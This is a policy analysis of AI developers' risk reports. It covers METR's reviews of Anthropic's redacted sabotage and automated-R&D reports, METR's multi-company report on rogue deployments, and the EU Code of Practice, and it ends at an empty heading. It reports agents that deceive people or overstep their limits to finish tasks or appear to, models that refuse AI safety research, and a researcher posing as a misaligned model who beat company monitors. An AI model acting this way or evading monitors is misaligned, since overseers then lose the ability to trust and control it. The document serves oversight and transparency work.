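METR and Anthropic tried out the four tests before the policy included them. In summer 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 would commit sabotage, meaning act on their own, against their developer's intentions, in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic (2025) said it redacted some passages because publishing them would directly increase the risk of misuse, and others because they were commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit", a phrase close to the wording of the Seoul commitment.

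Anthropic sent METR a draft on 20 August. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its staff saw the original and redacted versions side by side, along with a critical review by an internal Anthropic team. They also received sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. They then asked for more information in writing and in calls.

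The redactions were relatively small and covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR thought this valuable because it assures readers that nothing is missing elsewhere. METR agreed with both stated reasons and found the balance reasonable.

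Two redactions mattered to METR's assessment. One removed an estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into training Opus 4 than its predecessor, which helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability. The other removed information about the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Without that information, METR could not have been confident that conclusions about Opus 4 also applied to Opus 4.1. METR thought that Anthropic was right to keep the details confidential but recommended summarising them, and Anthropic added some information to the public report. Readers could then see that the evidence existed and which conclusions depended on it. But METR could not check the computing estimate directly, so both METR and readers had to rely on Anthropic for it.

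METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability and that Anthropic knew of no unusual reason to distrust its test results. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers or reveal which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic invited staff to volunteer. METR managed to interview only one employee before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

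Anthropic changed one answer after METR asked for details. It had first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, but it investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published some information on the subject in another model's system card. This is good evidence that confidential questioning can correct a public document, but it also shows that a developer can be wrong about its own training when it fills in a checklist.

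An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones with Anthropic's report. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised the report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

### Five redactions in the Claude Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic's next report on sabotage, the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, had five redactions, each with a footnote. Anthropic labelled four as "intellectual property protection" and one as "public safety reasons". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, found two of the labels imprecise. One passage labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR would have labelled the public safety redaction "public safety and operational security reasons".

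These corrections are small, but most readers have only the label to go on. The first mistake is easy to make because the policy lists confidential business information under the heading of intellectual property. A reader who sees that heading might assume the passage describes a training technique, when it could be about something else a competitor would like to know.

METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. However, it thought Anthropic could publish some information from one of them with little downside. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions, and METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible.

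Much more of the confidential information reached METR through private correspondence. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers led it to drop or soften criticisms even though the public report didn't contain the explanations. For example, METR had objected that nobody had analysed why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic privately explained the cause. The review mentions this explanation but doesn't disclose it.

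In another case, METR had a significant concern about whether some of the model's training tasks rewarded seeking power. Anthropic sent more results from its automated check of the tasks, and METR downgraded the concern to minor. It also disclosed that the check had failed to run on 4% of the tasks.

Anthropic privately told METR that one of its published experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to do suspicious work unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the report's other experiments.

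METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included any of this information in the report, because the four tests apply only to redactions and the information was never in the full report.

Anthropic did add some of the information to the report. METR reviewed versions from 11 February and 3 March, and in response to Anthropic's revisions it removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its second review. When it published both reviews, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version, and promised another review if any change materially affected its opinion.

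### A survey behind the February 2026 report

Anthropic published its first risk report under the new policy in February 2026. The report's contents page lists one item as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers know that something is missing but can't tell its subject from the entry.

METR reviewed one section, on the risk that models would automate R&D. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions in it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes, however, that the section relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including internal research tests and a staff survey. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold this evidence.

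Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, mainly on the basis of a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could do the job within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

METR saw the questionnaire and found that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. One table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see", which might have nudged people towards understating the model's abilities. Five employees initially gave more worrying answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. One never directly answered the question, and in its summary of the original review, METR objected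 that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no.

METR published its findings in May. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this, and would probably have disagreed if it had only that evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

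None of the survey's flaws was behind a redaction. Anthropic had condensed the survey into a few sentences that looked complete. Such a summary can mislead readers more than a blacked-out paragraph because they have no reason to suspect that anything important is missing. The policy's redaction rules do little about this and could make it worse, since a company that wanted to report fewer redactions could put less into the full report. The reviewer's duty to judge whether a report contains enough information is a better protection, but it applies only when there is a review.

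### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second risk report under the policy, a 186-page document, on 14 August 2026. Citing recent cybersecurity incidents, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). In the report, Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it does not plan to release.

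*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, describes two unusual redactions. Anthropic withheld some specific weaknesses in its internal monitoring to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data. Future models might otherwise learn from the public version how to avoid detection. The concern is reasonable, and the blogger accepts it but calls the redaction a notable gap in transparency.

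The other redaction is harder on readers. Anthropic lists ten measures that protect its models' weights from theft, but it has removed caveats about six of them without identifying which six. This satisfies the promise to disclose that redactions exist. But readers have to treat all ten measures as possibly having a serious exception, and they don't get what METR praised in the pilot, which was marking each redaction where it occurs. Anthropic may have hidden the positions deliberately, since identifying the six measures would show a thief which protections to try first.

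Mowshowitz had been sceptical of risk reports, but this one changed his mind because it revealed alarming things that Anthropic did not have to disclose. His view of Anthropic improved moderately, assuming "they are not silently omitting the worst of it". He also noted that the Trust had not used its power to request an outside review, and said he would at least request one next time.

METR reviewed parts of the report anyway. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight. The review came out on 20 October, more than two months after the report.

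### Employee-like access

By then Anthropic had announced a different arrangement. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which Anthropic published on 15 October, says the company had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators would see that information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. According to the Japanese journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026), the team has six members, who can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors can. Anthropic also gave them computers and a place to work, and it can't veto the publication of their risk analysis.

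This access lets reviewers look for problems that the company hasn't noticed and that its documents therefore omit. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, discusses incidents in which Anthropic's models acted harmfully during tests. Anthropic says the earliest happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. It began looking through its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A reviewer who read a risk report in May would have learned nothing about the April incident, but one who could search the records might have found it.

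METR published the first results on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Disagreements like this matter because the policy lets Anthropic decide whether a model is highly capable.

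The accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), the main finding was that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. The policy's similar-sounding threshold uses a different baseline, progress made without much help from AI.

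METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. The redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose this, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

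The stated reason is partly commercial and partly about safety, because methods that speed up AI research would help competitors and could also speed up the whole industry. Outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration counted. The result is much less transparent than the 2025 pilot or METR's cross-company report of spring 2026. Only two redactions in the pilot were material, and in the cross-company report METR could state that, apart from noted exceptions, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

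| METR's review | Anthropic's rights over METR's text | What changed as a result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Review before publication, with an informal understanding that it was only to prevent leaks | Nothing |
| March 2026: sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | Redaction and veto | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about training |
| May 2026: automated R&D, in the February risk report | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
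| October 2026: misalignment, in the August risk report | Redaction and veto | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| November 2026: acceleration of AI research at Anthropic | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic used its rights very little while METR was mostly reading finished reports and supporting documents, but used them heavily once METR could look closely at the company's own research. That is to be expected, because a reviewer with more access will base more of its conclusions on material that nobody else can see.

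### The choice of reviewer

Anthropic chooses its own reviewers, much as the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod had its own adviser. Anthropic's policy has several protections against reviewers who would go easy on the company. The reviewing organisation, the individuals involved and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals and their superiors also can't have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Since April 2026 the Trust has had to approve each choice. Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic would exclude a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies.

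The word "entirely" makes the standard easy to meet. An organisation that specialises in testing the most advanced models needs their developers' cooperation, even if it takes no money from them, and a developer that disliked a review could choose a different reviewer next time.

METR's record is the best reply to this objection. QinetiQ supported the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports, whereas METR read closely enough to find one miscounted answer in a survey of 16 people. METR also called Anthropic's evidence inadequate at a time when the company could have vetoed the review.

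A veto can distort such a record, since outsiders would never see a review that Anthropic had blocked. But Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was working on the reviews published in March and May while they were underway, so people would probably have noticed if one had not appeared. METR had wanted to limit Anthropic's right to redact, and that seems to have happened by November.

Anthropic writes in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. This could take the form of national regulation. Until such a system exists, a company can choose not to arrange any outside review. GovAI considers risk reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

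### Reviews that follow release

METR published its review of Opus 4 in October 2025, five months after the model's launch. This delay is largely built into the policy. Risk reports don't accompany each new model, and even in a full review, the outside reviewer has 30 days to comment on a report the chief executive has already approved.

The delay also affects the evidence. METR wrote that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That record is reasonable evidence about a model already in use, but it isn't available when deciding whether to release the model. It is also weak evidence against slow or hidden sabotage, which might not cause a visible incident for a long time.

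In Anthropic's defence, a system card accompanies each release, and a review of one model can improve the argument for the next. The company must publish a separate analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. It says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may later require this. METR's team inside the company could also notice problems earlier. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and the policy gives outside reviewers no power to delay a release.

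### Trust in METR

The public now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic about anything behind a redaction. That is an improvement, because METR does not profit from a model's release. METR also publishes much of what was missing in the Nimrod case: the material it received, the dates, the questions it asked, its disagreements and Anthropic's rights over the text. These details let readers see that METR did the work. Anthropic employees who have read the full reports could also object if METR misdescribed the reports.

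Readers can't check METR's judgement. Mowshowitz found some of the claims in the August report hard to evaluate as an outsider, particularly those about how Anthropic trains its models, the subject it redacts most readily. This was harder in November, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. Another competent group might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

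Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. But the policy requires only one outside reader for each section, so additional reviewers could share the work without checking each other's judgement. Having two groups separately assess the same redacted evidence and publish any disagreement would be more useful.

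Anthropic could also let its redactions expire. Section 3.5 sets no date for reconsidering them, although commercial secrets lose value quickly because the industry replaces its models within months. The differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were worth protecting in 2025 but are probably much less valuable now. If Anthropic published them, outsiders could check one of the two redactions that METR relied on in its first review.

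## Models used inside the company: METR's report on four developers

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports began with a document the company had already written. There may be no such document when a developer's staff use an unreleased model for the company's research, because developers normally write system cards for releases. An unreleased model also has no customers to find faults that the developer missed.

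Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it carries out "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems. A misaligned model doing these tasks could distort safety research, plant flaws in code or corrupt the training data of its successors. Other researchers count only models that nobody outside the company can use. Under their definition, the reports would no longer cover a model once it was released, even if the company still used it to write code for the next one.

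Internal systems also change continuously as staff train them further and connect them to new tools, so there is no obvious time to report on them. Outsiders would learn the most about the risk from details such as which parts of training the model runs and how long it works without supervision, but competitors would also learn from those details how the company does its research.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

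In late 2025, METR (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. It published the first Frontier Risk Report, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part, on 19 May 2026, covering February and March. The report is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on its agreements with the four companies.

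The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how they behaved and how staff controlled them. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's announcement, reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could then decide which of its non-public evidence went into the public report, but none had editorial control.

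The report is about AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. METR examined whether agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity, and its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the answers.

To assess the agents' means, METR gave them six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. The agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

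The evidence on motive came mainly from real incidents. METR collected them from system cards, its own tests and the companies, which reported some privately. It rated each incident by how far the agent knowingly went beyond its instructions and how much it did to avoid detection. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of an agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power.

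A model's opportunity to cause harm depended on how well the company monitored it. The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied, and they could be disabled or fooled. METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned model, and got past the monitors with modest effort. However, they could not see his notes, and METR judged that they would have caught him almost immediately if they had. Because the most advanced models had to do their hard thinking in writing, METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what he did.

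METR found that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The finding about investigations is reassuring only if the company has a reason to investigate.

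### Findings by company and in aggregate

Some of METR's statements apply to all four companies. METR wrote, for example, that none of their most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. But its summary didn't name the companies with poor monitors when it called monitoring "of variable quality". The main exception to this anonymity is Anthropic, which let a METR researcher work inside the company. A published account describes how he beat its monitors. Readers could easily conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was the worst of the four, when it may only have been the most closely examined.

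Because METR holds confidential information from several competing companies, it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, gives each unreleased model an animal codename and lets only the researchers testing a model see its answers (METR, 2026). Staff may not use non-public information to comment on a company. They should also avoid blanket remarks, such as saying that no lab has anything close to a certain ability, except in official communications. Without rules like these, companies would have little reason to give METR access. But the rules also prevent METR's staff from informally telling the public which company to worry about.

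A report on several companies can still show things that a company's own report can't. METR ran its own tests, so readers don't have to compare results that each developer produced in its own way. It could also look for the same behaviour at different companies. If one company's agent cheats and covers it up, that company might have made a mistake, but similar behaviour at several companies suggests a problem with how the whole industry trains models. No single developer has the evidence to distinguish the two, because competitors don't share their incident reports with it.

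The disadvantage of a general finding is that it can hide problems at the weakest company. A rogue deployment at one developer could do serious harm even if the other three had good monitoring. Participation was also voluntary. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* notes that xAI has given METR access for other work, but xAI was not among the four.

METR considers assessing a company periodically much more promising for misalignment risk than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. It has since proposed that developers work with it on internal incidents, whether agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up research. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access to models and let it use them for free.

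### What Charnock and colleagues would disclose

METR's assessment took months and needed each company's cooperation. Charnock and colleagues propose a more routine report, issued every 90 days or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. They prefer a separate report to a chapter in a system card, because a chapter could miss work that did not contribute to the model being released. Their proposal has four categories.

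| Category | For the public | For reviewers or regulators only |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on a few public tests of AI research skills; broad differences from released models; a summary of computing power | Detailed computing figures; at first, how internal and public models are related |
| Usage | General types of task, such as coding or generating training data | The specific training processes that use the models; how much autonomy the models have |
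| Safety mitigations | Methods of shaping behaviour; general or redacted accounts of safeguards | Details of monitors and classifiers, and of the weaknesses that tests found |
| Governance | Summaries of prohibited uses, staff rules and how often the company reviews them | Which employees have access; details of audits |

Computing power is the most sensitive item related to capabilities. A model can do much more if the company lets it run for longer, so the share of computing that goes to internal models helps outsiders estimate what those models can do, but it also reveals the company's strategy. Charnock and colleagues would publish a summary figure and share the raw numbers only with confidential readers. Disclosing that an internal model belongs to a new family could alert competitors to a training run well before release. That information is sensitive only for a while, so the developer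 could publish it after a short delay.

Summary figures need careful definitions, because a company free to choose its measure could make its research look fast or slow. Anthropic reported that in 2026 its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Charnock and colleagues cite another Anthropic figure, an average fourfold productivity gain for staff using its Mythos Preview model. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. All three figures could be right, since they measure different things.

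Rounding can also affect how much readers learn. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report said about how much AI was speeding up research. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's policy uses a doubling to define dramatic acceleration, so readers needed to know how close the estimate was, and Anthropic could have told them without revealing anything about its methods.

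Charnock and colleagues propose telling the public only the general types of task models are used for, because details could reveal how a company organises its research. That is a good reason to withhold the exact steps in a training process, but a weaker one for withholding how long models work without human direction. The proposal measures this time only as seconds, minutes, hours or days, which would tell a competitor little. The main downside for the company would be public scrutiny, and a developer could reasonably publish an answer this broad.

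The proposal also leaves unclear whether companies should publish figures on human review. One of its four highest priorities is the share of changes to the training process that a human expert checks. An appendix describes the burden of disclosing this as minimal, but suggests that the figure may belong in private summaries for regulators because it could expose gaps in oversight. The other three priorities are the behaviours that a company monitors and how it would respond to them, the main differences in ability between its internal models and public ones, and the safety measures in place.

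Governance is the easiest category to publish. Publishing a rule against models changing their own weights, for instance, reveals almost nothing sensitive. Anthropic has disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview for misalignment before using it widely inside the company. One risk of publishing is that a company will cite a competitor's weaker rules to excuse its own.

For now, Charnock and colleagues let each developer decide what is public and what is confidential, and they acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could later be used against them. But a false statement about internal use can only be used against a company if somebody discovers that it was false, so they also want more assessments like METR's.

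### Alignment practices and safeguards

Charnock and colleagues distinguish two kinds of safety measure. Alignment practices shape how a model tends to behave, for example by training it on written principles. Safeguards, such as monitors and classifiers, catch particular violations by a hostile user or a misaligned model. Describing what a monitor reads and ignores might help someone get around it, which is generally not true of describing the principles. Rein's experiment at Anthropic supports this, since he had inside access to the monitoring and got past it without much trouble.

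The distinction works well for security, but it doesn't show whether publication would help competitors. Anthropic cites training information as an example of commercially sensitive material it can't share. The practices that Charnock and colleagues consider safest to describe could therefore be among those a company most wants to keep confidential.

Outsiders also need some of this information to interpret safety results. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on alignment tests. METR had a similar problem with chains of thought. If a company had trained a model to make its reasoning look clear, monitors that read the reasoning would be less trustworthy. The companies told METR that they had not intentionally done this. Much of the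 argument for monitoring depends on this short statement, which would be of little use to a competitor.

More detail would also benefit safety. Cotra writes that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from publications, because sharing it privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Researchers at AI companies have told her that they study rivals' system cards and risk reports for this purpose, but she finds that these documents rarely contain enough detail to be as useful as they could be.

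### Whether companies would look less hard for problems

Charnock and colleagues accept that developers under pressure to disclose the problems they find might examine their own governance less closely, much as Kolt and colleagues feared for test results. The reasoning is sound, but there is little direct evidence of how large the effect is. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. This is mildly encouraging, but the research covers people who know somebody else will check their work, not a company choosing what to investigate.

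A company that must publish only the problems it knows about has an incentive not to look for more. Charnock and colleagues instead ask how the developer has tested its safeguards, including whether it has tried to get a model to fool the monitors. A company that had run no such tests would have to admit it. Outside testing weakens the incentive further, because the company can't prevent an embarrassing result by choosing not to test.

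Charnock and colleagues also suggest that reviewers agree to keep some findings confidential, so that developers are more willing to cooperate. METR partly did this in its pilot, writing private reports for the companies and a joint report for the public. The companies told METR about incidents they had not published. This is some evidence that confidentiality encourages candour, though METR can't know how many incidents the companies left out.

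Cotra's essay argues that if evaluators publish only an overall judgement, nobody can tell whether they investigated properly, and a company could choose friendly evaluators without being noticed. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers have to trust their honesty but not their judgement. One partial solution is to describe an incident without naming the company. Readers could still judge how deceptive the agent was, although with only four companies in the report, the details might reveal which one it was.

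### Competitive pressure

Figures on internal use could speed up competition if other developers learn better methods from them or come to fear falling behind. Charnock and colleagues worry mainly about the fear of falling behind, which is one reason they would send detailed figures on computing power to regulators or to reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements. They consider the remaining risk minimal.

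Anthropic's redactions from METR's November study addressed the other danger. They left public METR's main finding, that Anthropic's AI development had sped up, although this is probably the finding most likely to worry a competitor. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported it for the Associated Press on the day it came out, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI itself was responsible for most of the acceleration. Competitors therefore know roughly how much faster Anthropic has become, but not how it did it. This division is sensible if the aim is to protect methods, but it does little to reduce the pressure to keep up, and the public has limited means of checking a striking figure.

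The effect of such figures on competitors is hard to measure, but companies don't seem to fear it much when they choose the figures themselves, as Anthropic did when it volunteered its eightfold increase in code. The same information could also help the industry slow down. Chan and Huamani note that during the 11 weeks or so when Anthropic was supplying METR with internal data, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow their work. A company is more likely to hold back if it can see that its competitors are doing so too, which is impossible if they all keep their rate of progress secret.

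On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), refusing to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. She also mentioned Amodei's proposal for a legal limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves. To enforce such a limit, a regulator would have to measure that speed, and would probably need much of the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the committee.

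## The EU Code of Practice: a full report for the regulator and a summary for the public

METR reads Anthropic's risk reports with Anthropic's permission, whereas the European Commission's AI Office can demand information from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Most of the leading developers have also agreed to send the office a full report on each of their most advanced models and to publish a summary where one is needed.

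These arrangements come from the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A Commission press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, gives examples, including biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to meet this duty. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the full text, including the Safety and Security chapter, which Zacherl helped to draft.

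### Signatories and non-signatories

In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter applies only to companies with the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed there would be five to 15 such companies.

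Meta refused to sign, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). The early list of signatories included no Chinese companies, according to TechInformed.

Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must tell the AI Office what they do instead and explain how this satisfies the law, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's. They may also get more requests for information and access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. The promise to publish summaries is part of the Code, so it doesn't bind companies that haven't signed. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

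### What the AI Office receives

A signatory first sends the AI Office its safety framework. Under Measure 1.1, the framework describes how the company assesses severe risks, how much risk it will accept and why, and which safeguards each level of risk would require. It also estimates when the company's models will exceed the highest risk level they have reached so far. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market and, under Measure 1.4, give the AI Office an unredacted version within five business days of approval. Each update needs a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. *Silent Revision* found that developers' public accounts of their changes left things out. A changelog can too, but the AI Office can compare the two full versions.

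The Model Report covers a particular model and comes close to a full safety case. Measure 7.2 requires the company to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. As evidence, Measure 7.3 requires all the relevant test results, an account of how the company ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

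The requirement for random samples is good because it stops the company from choosing the most flattering examples. Details of the method matter too, since METR found the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey only after it saw the questionnaire.

Measure 7.7 bars companies from redacting the AI Office's copy unless national security laws require it. A company therefore can't withhold a passage because it contains a trade secret or dangerous biological information. National security laws might still prevent an American developer from showing a European regulator some of its most sensitive tests, because governments classify much of what they know about nuclear weapons.

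The company must provide the report by the time it puts the model on the market. The company can take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the justification and any major changes in the wider risks, but it can leave out the test results. People could therefore use a model for three weeks before the regulator sees its test results.

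Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report if something seriously undermines the report's justification, such as a serious incident or a new ability. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

The Model Report also covers some internal use. It describes how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or test other models, and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months. But a company only has to write a report for a model it puts on the market, so a model that stays inside the company, like Anthropic's Model 2, apparently doesn't need one.

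The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are shorter. Measure 9.3 gives a company two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its models badly may report an incident long after it happened and still meet the deadline.

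### What the public receives

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove sensitive commercial information and material that would make safeguards or security less effective if published. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model.

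The table compares the contents of a Model Report with the minimum that the Code sets for its summary.

| Subject | Full Model Report | Minimum for the public summary |
|---|---|---|
| The model (7.1) | Design, training, abilities, uses, versions, intended behaviour and the standing instructions it receives | Nothing specific |
| Reasons for going ahead (7.2) | Detailed justification, safety margins, when the justification would fail, and how the company decided | Nothing specific |
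| Risk assessment (7.3) | Threat modelling, risk estimates with and without safeguards, all relevant test results, methods and random samples | High-level description of the results |
| Safeguards (7.3) | Every safety measure, how it meets the Code's standard, and its limitations | High-level description |
| Security (7.3) | Which attackers the company aims to stop, and every measure against them | High-level description |
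| Future development (7.3) | Plans for the next six months and expected changes in ability | Nothing specific |
| Outside evaluations (7.4) | Available reports from external evaluators, and why the company chose them or used none | Nothing specific |
| Wider changes in risk (7.5) | For example, new designs or training methods that greatly improve models | Nothing specific |

A summary of the whole report should presumably mention the other subjects too, but the Code doesn't specify how much detail to give. The most serious gap is in the reasons for going ahead, because a company could describe its test results and safeguards at a high level without telling the public how much risk remains or what would change its decision.

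The condition on publishing is also weaker than the Seoul commitment to publish by default, because a company could argue that a summary isn't necessary. Outsiders often find mistakes, so publishing does help to assess the risk, but the Code lets the company decide, at least initially, whether the condition is met. Measure 10.2 doesn't require companies to weigh commercial secrets against the benefit to society or to mark what they have removed.

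OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its public summary of the framework it gives the AI Office. In July, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that the company had also outlined how its work on safety, security and transparency matches the Code. The Code doesn't require the summary for an individual model to be a separate document, so a system card could probably serve. The GPT-6 Astra card easily exceeds the minimum for test results. But the AI Office should also receive an assessment of the remaining risk, which OpenAI has not promised to publish.

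The public can also learn from independent evaluators. Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, companies must give an adequate number of them free access to their most capable models on the market, including the models' chains of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards. A company can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This is stronger protection than METR had in November, when Anthropic could redact METR's study. However, it covers tests of models on the market, not investigations of a company's own research.

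### Confidentiality and requests for documents

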